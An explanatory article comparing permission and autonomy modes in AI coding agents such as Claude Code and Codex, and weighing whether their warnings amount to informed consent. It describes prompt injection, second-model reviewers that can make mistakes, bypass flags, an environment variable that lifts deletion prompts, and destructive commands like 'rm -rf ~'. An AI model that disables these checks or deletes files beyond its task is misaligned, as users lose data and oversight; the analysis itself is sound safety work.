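# Autonomy settings in AI coding and agent tools, and whether their warnings give informed consent

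## What is an autonomy setting, and when is the user asked to agree?

An autonomy setting is a control in an AI tool that determines which actions the tool's agent may take without asking the user. In coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the choices range from requiring the user's approval for nearly every action to letting the agent run with no checks. Each choice is an autonomy level, which the products call a permission mode or an approval mode. Vendors attach warnings to the more permissive levels, and a user who picks one has in some sense agreed to whatever the agent does next. Informed consent is the voluntary authorization of a competent person who knows and understands what matters to the decision. Whether the user's agreement meets that standard depends on what the vendor told the user and when.

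An agent here means an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or using websites. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the word has no standard definition. They quote OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's description stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. Neither description specifies how closely the user supervises the work, which depends largely on the autonomy level.

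### From a request to a finished task

Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing test and push the fix". A test is a small program that checks whether other code behaves as intended, and to push is to send recorded changes to the shared copy of a project, usually on a server that colleagues also use. A plain chatbot could only answer with advice. An agent works in a loop, which Anthropic describes in its guide to Claude Code as gathering context, taking action and verifying the result, with each result informing the next step. Here the loop might go like this:

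1. The agent runs the project's tests and reads the error message.
2. It searches for the relevant files and reads them.
3. It edits one file to correct the fault.
4. It installs a package (ready-made code that someone else has published) which the project lists among its requirements but which is missing from this computer.
5. It runs the tests again.
6. It records the change and pushes it, in one combined command.

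Anthropic's worked example ends after the agent reruns the tests. The installation and the push are ordinary additional steps that involve systems beyond the user's computer.

The programmer wrote one sentence and specified only the push. The model chose the file, package and commands. Anthropic recommends delegating this way, by giving the agent context and direction without listing files or commands. By default, the agent can run any command that the user could run from the same terminal.

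Some of these actions are easier to undo than others. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before the agent edits it, so the user can restore the earlier version. These copies can't undo changes to remote systems such as databases or live services, which Anthropic tells users to control through the permission mode and permission rules. In the example, the user's agreement matters most for the push, because colleagues may copy the change before anyone notices a mistake.

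### Where the permission prompts fall

A permission prompt is a request, shown while the agent works, to allow or refuse one action. In Manual mode, the Claude Code level at which the user reviews most actions, the agent can read and search files within the project without a prompt. The other five actions each produce a prompt: the first test run, the edit, the installation, the second test run and the push.

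Anthropic's documentation on permissions includes a real prompt for the test run. The prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`), a line saying that the command requires approval, and four answers. The user can say yes, say yes and stop further prompts for commands that begin with `npm test`, say yes and switch to a more permissive level, or say no.

The second of those answers creates an allow rule, which lets a class of actions run without a permission prompt. The second test run then needs no prompt, and the count falls from five to four. Claude Code saves the rule for later sessions anywhere in the same repository, the folder that holds the project and its history. Anthropic limits the breadth of such rules by offering the "don't ask again" option only when the prompt can show everything that the option would allow. But the rule matches the text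 of a command, which may reveal little about the command's effect. `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration file defines as its test, so a later edit to that file changes what the user has allowed without changing the rule. Rules that users write themselves can be even looser. Anthropic gives the example of a rule for `devbox run *`, a command that launches other commands. The rule would also approve `devbox run rm -rf .`, which attempts to delete everything in the current folder.

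A sandbox is a technical limit on what an agent's commands can reach, whatever the user has approved. In Claude Code it is off by default, and it covers shell commands (those typed at a terminal) but not the agent's built-in tools for editing files. Anthropic offers two versions. One keeps all the usual permission prompts. The other, auto-allow, drops the prompt for most commands that run inside the sandbox, even in Manual mode. Under auto-allow, both test runs proceed without a prompt. The edit still triggers one because it uses a file tool, and the installation and the push each trigger one when they first try to contact a server the user has not yet allowed. The user therefore sees three prompts, two of them about a network address rather than the whole command.

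Changing the autonomy level has the largest effect on the number of prompts. At a level that accepts file edits automatically, only the prompt for the edit disappears. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions and allows or blocks them in place of the user. Anthropic's list of what this reviewer allows by default includes installing packages that a project already declares and pushing to the repository in use, so the whole task can finish without a prompt. In bypass mode, the most permissive level, nearly all actions run without a prompt or an automated check.

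Codex has a different default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes a sandbox mode, which determines what the agent can technically do, from an approval policy, which determines when it must ask. In a project under version control, the recommended setting lets Codex edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but it turns off network access and makes the folder's version history read-only. Codex therefore asks the user before two steps, the installation and the push.

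Applied to the example task, the two companies' documented rules give the following counts, assuming no earlier rules or approved servers:

| Setting | First test | Edit | Install | Second test | Push | Total prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | prompt | prompt | prompt | prompt | prompt | 5 |
| Manual mode, allow rule saved at the first test | prompt | prompt | prompt | none | prompt | 4 |
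| Manual mode, sandbox with auto-allow | none | prompt | prompt for server | none | prompt for server | 3 |
| Claude Code, edits accepted automatically | prompt | none | prompt | prompt | prompt | 4 |
| Codex, recommended setting | none | none | prompt | none | prompt | 2 |
| Claude Code, auto mode | none | none | none | none | none | 0 |
| Claude Code, bypass mode | none | none | none | none | none | 0 |

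The totals are a poor guide to risk. Auto mode and bypass mode both score zero, but a second model screens commands in auto mode, while nothing screens them in bypass mode. A sandbox and a broad allow rule both remove prompts, but only the sandbox limits what can go wrong.

Vendors give two reasons for wanting fewer prompts. One is convenience. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced that level, Anthropic observed that users cannot start a large task and walk away if they have to approve every file change and command. The other is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer more permission prompts. Anthropic gave this as a reason for building the sandbox, arguing that constantly clicking "approve" can make development less safe. It reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but that figure does not show whether staff read the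 remaining prompts more carefully.

### Three moments of agreement

A user of these tools may be said to agree at three different moments, and the user knows something different at each.

One point at which the user may agree is the choice of an autonomy level. This choice comes before the work, often before the user has thought of the task, so the user gives blanket consent, which is one agreement covering a whole class of future actions not yet specified. The choice can also take very little action. In current versions of Claude Code, sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode by default, so a user who never opens the settings is already in it. A notice appears when the default first takes effect. A user who has left auto mode can return to it by pressing a key combination, with no confirmation step. In a company, an administrator may have fixed the level in advance,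 so that the user makes no choice.

When a user first starts an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, Claude Code displays a separate dialog in which the user must accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks, or the program closes. Claude Code records the acceptance in the user's personal settings and skips the dialog in later sessions. A single keystroke can therefore apply to months of work on projects that did not exist when the user pressed the key. The user can learn from the warning what kind of risk to expect, but not which command will cause trouble.

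Approval of a single action comes last and is the most specific. The agent has proposed a particular command, and the user can read it before it runs. The user has the best information at this moment, if they can interpret the command and still have the patience to try. Users also face this request most often, so approval fatigue affects it more than the other two.

The products sometimes combine these moments. A user who answers the test prompt with "Yes, and switch to auto mode" approves one harmless command and also gives up most later prompts, including the one for the push. Choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" extends the approval to later sessions. Whether an agreement is informed therefore has to be judged separately for each moment, because a user may understand the command on the screen but have no clear idea what the chosen level permits.

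### Scales of automation

Engineers had scales for dividing work between people and machines long before AI agents existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles, contains the best-known one, which has ten levels. A summary from GSAW (2020) gives the lowest four: (1) the human performs the entire task; (2) the computer offers options; (3) the computer offers options and suggests one; (4) the computer selects an action and the human chooses whether to go ahead. Of these, the fourth is closest to a permission prompt. At the tenth level, the machine does everything without the human.

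Sheridan and Verplank meant their scale of automation to counter a popular belief that a system was either automated or not, according to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. Critics later complained that the scale didn't tell designers how to use it, but the textbook says it was never meant to.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, adapted the idea to present-day agents. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a design decision separate from capability: a very able agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Their five levels take their names from the user's role. To compare them, they imagine the same agent receiving the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI, at every level:

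- As operator, the user plans and directs the research, and the agent helps on demand, for instance by summarizing a report.
- As collaborator, the user shares the plan and the work with the agent and can take over any part of it.
- As consultant, the user supplies preferences and feedback while the agent leads, but cannot directly take control.
- As approver, the user hears from the agent only when it needs something such as a password, or a sign-off on a consequential step.
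- As observer, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing more.

Such scales have begun to influence risk management. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses the five roles in a scoring scheme for organizations. The scheme places any agent whose user is only an observer directly in the highest of three risk tiers.

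The roles do not correspond exactly to a product's settings. Feng and colleagues put the approver at the second-highest level of autonomy, but Claude Code users approve the most actions in Manual mode, where the agent has little freedom. Bypass mode resembles the observer's level, except that the user can interrupt the agent and type a correction. One setting can also give the user two roles in a single task, as when Codex edits a file without asking but stops for approval before it pushes. A sandbox does not fit on the scale because it changes what the agent can reach and may leave the user's role unchanged.

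The mismatch arises because a product setting specifies which actions the agent takes without asking, while the user's role depends partly on what the user does. Someone who approves every prompt unread is an approver in name only. Feng and colleagues raise this problem, which they call "meaningless rubber stamping", but leave it open. Users also may not know which role they have. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their own role in working with an agent, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over.

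## What does each level allow, and what is the user told on choosing it?

A user can learn what an autonomy level permits from its name, what appears on screen when they select it, and the vendor's documentation. The documentation is usually the most specific and the easiest to miss, since users don't have to open it before changing a setting.

### Claude Code's six modes

Claude Code's levels are Manual, accept edits, plan, auto, don't ask and bypass permissions. In a terminal, Shift+Tab moves between most of them, and a status bar shows the current one, for example "accept edits on". Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* described all six in September 2026, and Anthropic had revised several details by late November.

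Manual mode allows only reading without approval, including a built-in set of read-only shell commands. Anthropic attaches no warning to the mode, though the user sees most actions before they run. Anthropic renamed the mode from "default" to "Manual" on July 3, 2026, according to the change list in Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026), but kept `default` as the value in settings files. Setting the mode to `default` therefore selects Manual, even though a user who sets nothing gets auto.

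Accept-edits mode allows more than its name suggests. It lets Claude Code edit files in the working folder and run seven common file commands there without asking. Two of these commands, `rm` and `rmdir`, delete files and folders. In September, Anthropic's summary table listed four of the seven followed by "etc.", but not `rm` or `rmdir`. Users had to read a longer description further down the page to find those two. Claude Code still asks before some deletions, such as removing the whole working folder, and before changing protected files, which include the project's version history and Claude Code's own settings.

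Pressing Shift+Tab once switches a user from Manual to accept-edits mode, and Anthropic documents no warning at that point. A user may also enter accept-edits mode without choosing it, because a project's shared settings file can start terminal sessions in that mode. Claude Code ignores such a file if it sets auto or bypass mode, so a downloaded project cannot put a user into either of those.

In plan mode, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan. Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. If auto mode is available, a second model screens the exploratory commands by default; otherwise, Claude Code prompts the user before running commands outside the read-only set. When the plan is ready, the usual answers are "Yes, and use auto mode", "Yes, manually approve edits" and "No, keep planning". Approving the plan therefore also means choosing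 an autonomy level. Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but pressing it while the approval question is open approves the plan, so Anthropic tells users to press Esc first.

In "don't ask" mode, Claude Code refuses every action that would otherwise prompt the user. It runs only actions the user has approved in advance, plus reads. Users could easily mistake it for a permissive mode because of its name. Anthropic intends it for scripts and for servers that test code automatically, where nobody is there to answer prompts. The mode never appears in the Shift+Tab cycle.

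Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews the riskier actions, still prompts the user in a few cases. It does so when a rule the user has written requires it, and it resumes prompting after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. In interactive sessions, it also prompts the first time the agent's file tools try to read something outside the working folder. The user can allow all such reads from then on, block them in every later session, or decide only about the current one. The user learns from this prompt about one consequence of the level as it arises, but won't see it again after choosing to keep allowing such reads.

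### The notice at the first auto session

The notice about the auto default links to the documentation. In a terminal, the notice appears once, at the top of the first session with that default. In VS Code, it is a card that stays until the user dismisses it. In the documentation, Anthropic warns that auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. A user who does not follow the link can use auto mode without seeing this warning.

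On the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, if users had already set a starting mode other than auto, Claude Code asks them once whether to switch to auto and keeps their setting if they decline. It switches users who had never set a starting mode without asking, and tells them in a notice.

Users can switch into auto mode by hand without a confirmation step, which appears to be a change. A copy of Claude Code's settings list hosted by brewpirate includes an option to skip "the auto-mode opt-in prompt", so at least one earlier version had a confirmation prompt. According to Morph's list, the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode" was added to permission prompts in late August 2026. Claude Code offers this answer for shell commands in Manual and accept-edits modes, except when one of the user's own rules forced the prompt, because auto mode would show that prompt anyway.

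Anthropic's advice on where to use auto mode has also loosened. When it announced the mode on March 24, 2026, Anthropic recommended that users keep it to isolated environments because the reviewing model might still allow some risky actions. By September, Anthropic listed the isolation needed for hands-off work in auto mode as "None", with a sandbox or a container (a sealed-off software environment) as extra protection. Several more months of experience with the reviewer may have given Anthropic good grounds for the change, but users received different advice about the same setting depending on when they learned about it.

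### The bypass dialog

Bypass mode removes prompts and the second model's review, and it also lets the agent change protected files. It still enforces rules that forbid an action or require asking the user first.

The main built-in exception is that Claude Code does not automatically run an `rm` or `rmdir` command that it recognizes as aimed at a "critical path", such as the user's home folder or the root of the file system. In a terminal, it shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown and blocks the command if nobody answers. After three unanswered prompts, it blocks further deletions of this kind immediately. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some commands and that other commands can delete the same folders.

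A user cannot enter bypass mode from an ordinary session. They have to enable it at launch, either in their settings or with a flag (an option typed after the program's name) such as `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. In VS Code they must first turn on a separate toggle, "Allow dangerously skip permissions". The first interactive session with the mode enabled opens with the dialog about accepting responsibility. Whether accepting has any legal effect is a separate question from whether the dialog informs the user.

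When a user accepts the warning, Claude Code saves a line in a settings file, `skipDangerousModePermissionPrompt`, that keeps the dialog from reappearing. The user can delete the line to see the warning again. An organization can also add the line to the settings it manages for its staff, and Claude Code then treats the warning as accepted even if the user has never seen it.

Claude Code shows no dialog in non-interactive runs, where a script starts it and no conversation follows. The most visible remaining caution is the flag's name, and the person who runs the script may not have typed the flag. Claude Code does refuse the few actions that would still have prompted in an interactive session. It is stricter with background sessions than with scripts, and refuses to start one in bypass mode if it finds no recorded acceptance. The user has to go through the dialog in an interactive session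 first.

Later choices take less effort. Once a user has made both bypass and auto modes available, the Shift+Tab cycle passes through bypass on the way to auto. According to Anthropic, selecting bypass mode in VS Code affects only the current conversation, whereas the desktop app remembers the selected mode for each folder. A user who follows a terminal session from a phone may see the wrong mode label, because terminal sessions never report bypass mode to the mobile app and its menu does not change when someone turns the mode on at the computer.

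Having bypass available also weakens plan mode. In interactive terminal sessions, Claude Code then stops blocking edits during planning. The model is still instructed to plan without editing, but any edit it attempts runs without a prompt, so a user who picks plan mode for safety is relying on the model to follow that instruction.

In its documentation, Anthropic advises users to run bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines without internet access. The launch check it describes only prevents Claude Code from starting in bypass mode as root, the administrator account, on Linux and macOS. Claude Code skips this check inside a sandbox it recognizes. It is otherwise up to users to follow the isolation advice.

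In November 2026 Anthropic's documentation also said that users could switch off the deletion prompt by setting an environment variable (a value that a program reads when it starts) called `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. Anthropic warns that a command such as `rm -rf ~`, which deletes the user's home folder, can then run without asking. Claude Code normally prints a line at every start to confirm that the variable is working. Users are therefore reminded of this narrow exemption in each session, but for the much broader mode it belongs to, they see only a single dialog and the words "bypass permissions on" in the status bar.

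### Codex's two controls

The sandbox and the approval policy in Codex are separate controls, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* defines three common settings for each.

For the sandbox:

- `read-only` lets Codex inspect files, but it needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- `workspace-write` lets it edit files and run routine commands within the project folder.
- `danger-full-access` removes the limits on files and on the network.

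For approvals:

- `untrusted` makes Codex ask before it runs any command outside a trusted set.
- `on-request` makes it ask only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox.
- `never` means that it does not ask.

A user has to know both settings to judge the risk. With `never` and `read-only`, Codex can only read files, because it has no way to request more access. It can do whatever the user's account can do under `never` and `danger-full-access`, a combination OpenAI calls full access.

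Most users see these combinations as three menu choices. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a Chinese-language help page that reproduces the English screens, covers both Codex and the ChatGPT desktop app. The first choice, "Ask for approval", combines `workspace-write` with `on-request`. The second keeps the same sandbox but sends requests for further access to an automated reviewer. The third is "Full access". In the desktop app, the second and third choices each appear in the menu only after the user enables them under Settings, and the user must then still select one to use it.

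The warnings appear next to those switches. The warning for the automated reviewer includes the sentence "Auto-review can make mistakes." The one for full access says that ChatGPT can edit any file on the computer and run commands with network access, without the user's approval, and that this "significantly increases the risk of data loss, leaks, or unexpected behavior". Both link to more information about elevated risks. The user therefore gets a fairly specific warning before a mode becomes available, but later turns the mode on in a different menu, below the text box.

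OpenAI uses a standard "Elevated Risk" label across its products, with an icon of an exclamation mark inside a shield. In the Codex documentation, OpenAI attaches the label to network access and full access. OpenAI says some network-related features carry risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. The main example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. OpenAI argues that some users may be comfortable with these risks and should be able to decide for themselves. That argument depends on users knowing what they are deciding, and a two-word label can only alert them that there is something to look up.

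A user can get full access at the command line with one flag, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or its short form, `--yolo`. OpenAI's settings table describes the effect as "No sandbox; no approvals" and adds "not recommended". The flag also makes Codex search the live web by default, which a user could not tell from either name. Codex normally searches a stored index of web pages, partly to reduce exposure to prompt injection.

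OpenAI does not let its own staff choose full access. Its internal configuration rules restrict Codex to the `read-only` and `workspace-write` sandboxes, and employees cannot override them (OpenAI, 2026). The company also blocks some web addresses and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Full access may still be reasonable for some individual users, since most have less to protect than a large company does. But a person considering it would probably want to know about OpenAI's rule, and the text beside the switch does not mention it.

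Users may also read third-party instructions before the vendor's. Growth Academy's *Codex Troubleshooting* offers a "2-minute fix" for people whose agent keeps stopping, and advises them to choose "Full access for a machine you control". The guide describes Codex as checking "before every step" by default, but according to OpenAI, the default lets Codex edit project files and run routine commands without asking. A reader who follows the guide could give up the sandbox to solve a problem that the default largely avoids.

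### Copilot, browser agents and ChatGPT

Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes three levels for GitHub Copilot in VS Code. Under Manual permissions, the default, the user reviews actions that no rule or earlier approval covers. Microsoft notes that "Manual doesn't mean that every command prompts." Under Assisted permissions, a model decides which actions need the user's review. Allow all skips ordinary confirmations, "including for destructive actions".

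Allow all permits less than its name suggests, because any active sandbox still applies. If the sandbox marks a folder as read-only, commands cannot write to it at any permission level. Claude Code's bypass mode gives weaker protection. Anthropic explains that, by default, Claude Code can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and bypass mode can approve the retry without a prompt. A user who wants commands to stay in the sandbox has to turn on a stricter setting.

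Microsoft also explains in unusual detail how to withdraw an approval. An approval for one session ends when the user starts a new session, but it returns if they resume the old one. An approval saved with "Always Allow" lasts until the user removes it. If they saved it while working on a remote machine, editing the settings on their own computer does not remove it. A separate command resets some tool confirmations but leaves terminal rules in place. Users may therefore believe they have cancelled a broad approval when it still applies.

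VS Code can also run Claude and Codex, and Microsoft writes its own warnings for their most permissive levels. For Claude's bypass mode, it warns that an agent's mistake or a prompt injection could lead to unintended file changes, command execution and actions on external services. For Codex's full access, it says that the computer's ordinary account permissions still apply but do not isolate the agent as the sandbox does. If the user switches to or from full access while Codex is working, a confirmation dialog lets the user choose when the change takes effect, either at once, which stops the current work, or after the work finishes.

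Claude in Chrome, an agent that acts inside a web browser, requires no programming knowledge. Anthropic's guide describes three permission modes in a drop-down menu on the chat box. In the strictest, "Manually approve", Claude stops before each action and the user chooses Allow or Deny. Anthropic previously called this mode "Ask before acting", so the name now describes what the user has to do instead of what the agent does. Another mode is "Automatically approve". Near the top of the guide, Anthropic tells readers to review a separate page on safe use before they start, so an explanation of the risks is one click further away than the explanation of the modes.

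ChatGPT users outside programming have the same three levels as Codex users. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?*, a review for general readers, quoted the settings text for full access and inserted "[sic]" after "run commands with network". A reader who doesn't know what a command is may not understand, as a programmer will, that the agent's commands can contact other computers, though the words about data loss and leaks are still clear. For apps connected to ChatGPT, such as an email account, OpenAI describes an approval card that identifies the app and the proposed action. The card takes less technical knowledge to understand than a shell command does.

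goose, a coding agent with its own terminal menu, puts the information in the menu itself. goose's Auto Mode carries the description "Full file modification, extension usage, edit, create and delete files freely". The user reads about deletion at the moment of selecting the mode, without opening another page.

The table compares the levels as the vendors document them.

| Level | What runs unasked | Warning | Moment shown |
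|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Reading | None | Not applicable |
| Claude Code, accept edits | Reading, edits and common file commands, including deletion, in the working folder | None | Not applicable |
| Claude Code, plan | Reading, and exploratory commands that the second model approves | None | Not applicable |
| Claude Code, auto | Nearly everything, with a second model reviewing riskier actions | Safety not guaranteed; keep reviewing sensitive operations | In documentation, linked from a notice at the first session that starts in auto by default |
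| Claude Code, don't ask | Reading and pre-approved actions; the rest fails | None | Not applicable |
| Claude Code, bypass | Nearly everything | User accepts responsibility; documentation adds "isolated environments" only | Dialog before the first interactive session; no dialog in scripts |
| Codex, Ask for approval | Reading, edits and routine commands in the project folder | None | Not applicable |
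| Codex, automated reviewer | The same, plus further access that the reviewer grants | Reviewer can make mistakes | Desktop app's settings, where the user enables the mode |
| Codex, Full access | Everything, with no sandbox | Data loss, leaks, unexpected behavior | Desktop app's settings, where the user enables the mode |
| Copilot, Manual | Actions covered by built-in rules or earlier approvals | Some commands run without a prompt | Documentation |
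| Copilot, Assisted | Actions that the reviewing model clears | Reviewer can make mistakes | Documentation |
| Copilot, Allow all | Ordinary tool use, within any active sandbox | Skips confirmation even for destructive actions | Documentation |
| Claude in Chrome, Manually approve | No actions | Read a separate page on risks first | Near the top of the guide |
| goose, Auto Mode | File changes and deletion | Menu text mentions deletion | On selecting the mode |

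### Which warnings name a harm

Relatively few of these warnings describe something that could happen to the user. OpenAI's text for full access mentions data loss and leaks, and goose's menu mentions deletion. Anthropic's warning about the environment variable includes a command that would erase the user's home folder. Microsoft's cautions are somewhat less specific, but "actions on external services" at least warns readers that the damage may extend beyond their own computer.

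Other warnings name the protection the user gives up. Anthropic's documentation says that bypass mode "offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions", and OpenAI's table entry for `--yolo` lists the two missing controls. An experienced programmer can work out the likely harms from these warnings, but they mean little to a newcomer who doesn't know what prompt injection is or what a sandbox prevents.

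The least informative warnings only urge caution. OpenAI follows its instructions for turning off the sandbox and approvals with "Use caution before doing so", but does not say there what precautions to take. OpenAI's *Permissions* reserves the unrestricted setting for cases in which "that broad access is intentional", but a person can intend to grant access without knowing what may result. The statement that a reviewer can make mistakes is similarly weak because it does not say what kind of mistakes or what damage they could cause.

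Snowflake, a data company whose coding agent also has an auto mode, is more specific on this point. It states that the mode "isn't a security boundary" because the reviewing model's decisions are probabilistic, so the reviewer can make mistakes. It also states that code on the user's own machine runs with no sandbox to contain them.

Unlike all of these, Claude Code's bypass dialog asks the user to accept responsibility for the agent's actions, according to Anthropic's description. One user might accept while imagining a few unwanted edits, and another while imagining the loss of a disk. They would be consenting to quite different risks, but Claude Code would record the same acceptance.

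Some of the clearest descriptions of harm are in documents that few users would open before changing a setting. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a safety report published with the model, OpenAI explains that simple requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can hide dangerous operations that lose data or corrupt a project. Users would recognize these as requests they might make. In an engineering article about auto mode, Anthropic called the flag for skipping permissions "unsafe in most situations". None of the warnings shown when a user chooses a level indicates how often things go wrong.

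### What the names convey

Anthropic and OpenAI both use a form of the word "danger" in the names of their most permissive settings. A user who types `--dangerously-skip-permissions` sees the word every time, an advantage over a dialog that appears once. The name of OpenAI's longer flag also includes what it removes, which is approvals and the sandbox. Anthropic's flag mentions only permissions, although the mode also removes the second model's review.

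Graphical menus tend to drop the word "danger". Claude Code's mode is called "Bypass permissions" in the VS Code menu, although the toggle that unlocks it includes "dangerously". Codex's `danger-full-access` becomes "Full access". People who prefer menus to typed commands are likely to include the less technical users, and they see the milder name when they choose. In the ChatGPT desktop app, the warning in Settings partly makes up for this.

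"YOLO" stands for "you only live once", a phrase people use to excuse taking a risk. In *The --full-auto Deprecation*, an independent guide to Codex, Vaughan (2026) argues that OpenAI had no need to retire `--yolo` because the name makes the risk self-evident. People who know the slang will see that there is a risk, but the name gives no hint of lost files or leaked passwords, and it treats recklessness as a joke. Some vendors have nonetheless adopted it officially. Posit's *Permissions & Trust* lists four levels for the company's assistant, from "restricted" through "normal" and "auto" to "YOLO".

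The programmer Simon Willison told an audience of Claude Code enthusiasts that "YOLO mode" was a better name for `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. He gave reasons to always use it and reasons to never use it, but the audience cheered only when he announced the first set. He said Claude Code feels like a completely different product in this mode because users can do something else while it solves hard problems. To such an audience, the joke name may serve partly as a recommendation.

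"Auto" is harder to interpret because its meaning varies by product. In Claude Code, a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions. Under OpenAI's `Auto` preset for Codex, the agent works inside a sandbox and asks the user before leaving it, with no second model involved. In goose, the agent changes and deletes files freely. Copilot's Autopilot mode keeps the agent working without further instructions but does not change what it may do without approval. In an older version of Copilot's chat that Microsoft is phasing out, however, Autopilot is a permission level that approves everything. A user who switches between these tools and assumes "Auto" means the same thing in each could have far less protection than they expect.

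OpenAI's `--full-auto` caused a similar problem within one product. The name sounds like the most permissive option, but OpenAI described it as the lower-risk preset, with the sandbox on and the agent asking before it went further. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model*, defines it in two incompatible ways on the same page, once with Codex asking on request and once with it never asking. If a specialist's guide is inconsistent about whether the agent will ask, an ordinary user is unlikely to infer it from the name. OpenAI has since deprecated the option for non-interactive runs, and Codex prints a warning when someone uses it there.

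Other names changed during 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* called the setting for the automated reviewer `guardian_subagent`, and by May it was `auto_review`. The desktop app calls this level "Auto-review" in its settings but uses a different name in the menu, which Growth Academy's guide gives in English as "Approve for me". A user who reads the warning in the settings therefore has to work out that it applies to the menu option.

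## What would informed consent to an autonomy level require?

A clear warning is only one part of informed consent. The most developed account of the other parts comes from medicine, where Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp gave it an influential form in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, later restated their view for an encyclopedia. Discussions of the subject usually list five conditions:

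- Disclosure: whoever asks for consent explains what matters to the decision.
- Understanding: the person grasps the explanation.
- Voluntariness: nobody else controls the person's decision.
- Competence: the person is able to understand and decide.
- Authorization: the person intentionally gives permission.

Beauchamp and Faden warn against requiring full disclosure and complete understanding, which would make consent impossible, and against accepting a signature alone, which would rob consent of its moral significance. They also object to treating disclosure as the whole of consent, which many doctors did. When a 1982 survey asked American physicians what "informed consent" meant to them, only 26% mentioned the patient's permission or agreement, and 9% mentioned the patient making a choice. A software vendor would make the same mistake if it assumed that users had consented because they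 were shown a warning.

### Authorization and the record of it

Beauchamp and Faden distinguish two meanings of informed consent. The first is autonomous authorization, in which a person intentionally permits a proposal that they substantially understand, without being controlled by anyone else. The second is approval that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signed hospital form. A mature 15-year-old may understand and authorize an operation even though the hospital will usually have to treat the consent as invalid, while an adult may sign a valid form without reading it.

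Claude Code's bypass mode allows two kinds of mismatch between recorded consent and actual authorization. When an organization accepts the warning in advance for its staff, consent is recorded even though the person at the keyboard hasn't authorized anything. An experienced programmer who puts the bypass flag in a script sees no dialog, but may know exactly what they are permitting.

A person must also understand that they are authorizing something. A Claude Code user who presses Shift+Tab to leave plan mode without knowing that the key also approves the plan does not meet this condition. Neither do users who start in auto mode only because they never set a starting mode, since at most they have not objected.

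Bioethicists call it "presumed consent" when a policy treats people as willing unless they opt out, as some countries do with organ donation after death. Defenders say this respects people's control over their own affairs as long as opting out is easy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. Critics call it a fiction, because silence expresses consent only where a convention gives it that meaning. Anthropic's notice about the auto default makes opting out easier, but a user who ignores it has still not given permission.

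Institutions can have good reasons for rules that fall short of the ideal. Beauchamp and Faden accept that hospitals must weigh a patient's need for explanation against efficiency and the interests of other patients. A vendor could likewise defend a short dialog as a reasonable compromise between informing users and letting them work, but it could not also treat the recorded keystroke as proof that the user understood.

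### Applying the conditions to software

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three legal standards for what a doctor must disclose. The professional standard covers what doctors conventionally mention, the reasonable-person standard covers what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and the individual standard covers what the particular patient would find pertinent. The professional standard has lost much of its influence in American, English and Welsh courts.

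For agents, a professional standard would be easy to meet, since vendors' own usual practice would define it and "use caution" might pass. A reasonable user would want to know that the agent can delete files unrelated to the task, send data to other computers and change systems that cannot be restored from a backup. The individual standard is harder to apply. An accountant would want to know that an autonomy level exposes clients' tax records stored on the same laptop, but the vendor does not know about those records when it writes the warning.

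People do not need expertise to be competent to consent. Patients can consent to treatment without medical training, and a ChatGPT user who has never heard of a shell command can be competent to decide whether to risk losing files. The vendor has to explain the risk in words that user already knows.

Philosophers disagree about what follows when someone fails to understand a good explanation. Faden and Beauchamp hold that the person has not autonomously authorized anything. Others hold that consent is valid as long as the person had a fair opportunity to understand. This second view helps vendors only if users had that opportunity, and a link shown once at the start of a session probably doesn't provide it.

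Whether consent is voluntary is harder to judge here than it usually is in medicine. A patient who must choose between an unpleasant treatment and death can still choose voluntarily, because the doctor did not create the disease. But a user who turns off permission prompts because Manual mode keeps interrupting is choosing between options that the same company designed. The worse the company makes the cautious option, the weaker the evidence that a user who picks the risky one is willing to take the risk.

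Defaults and suggested answers also influence which autonomy level users choose. Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, argues that a nudge undermines a patient's voluntary consent if and only if it cannot be "interpersonally justified" to that patient. By this test, Anthropic's offer of "Yes, and switch to auto mode" inside a permission prompt would be acceptable if the company could give the user a good reason for it, such as evidence that auto mode is safer than approving prompts while tired. Wanting to increase use of the product would not be a good enough reason.

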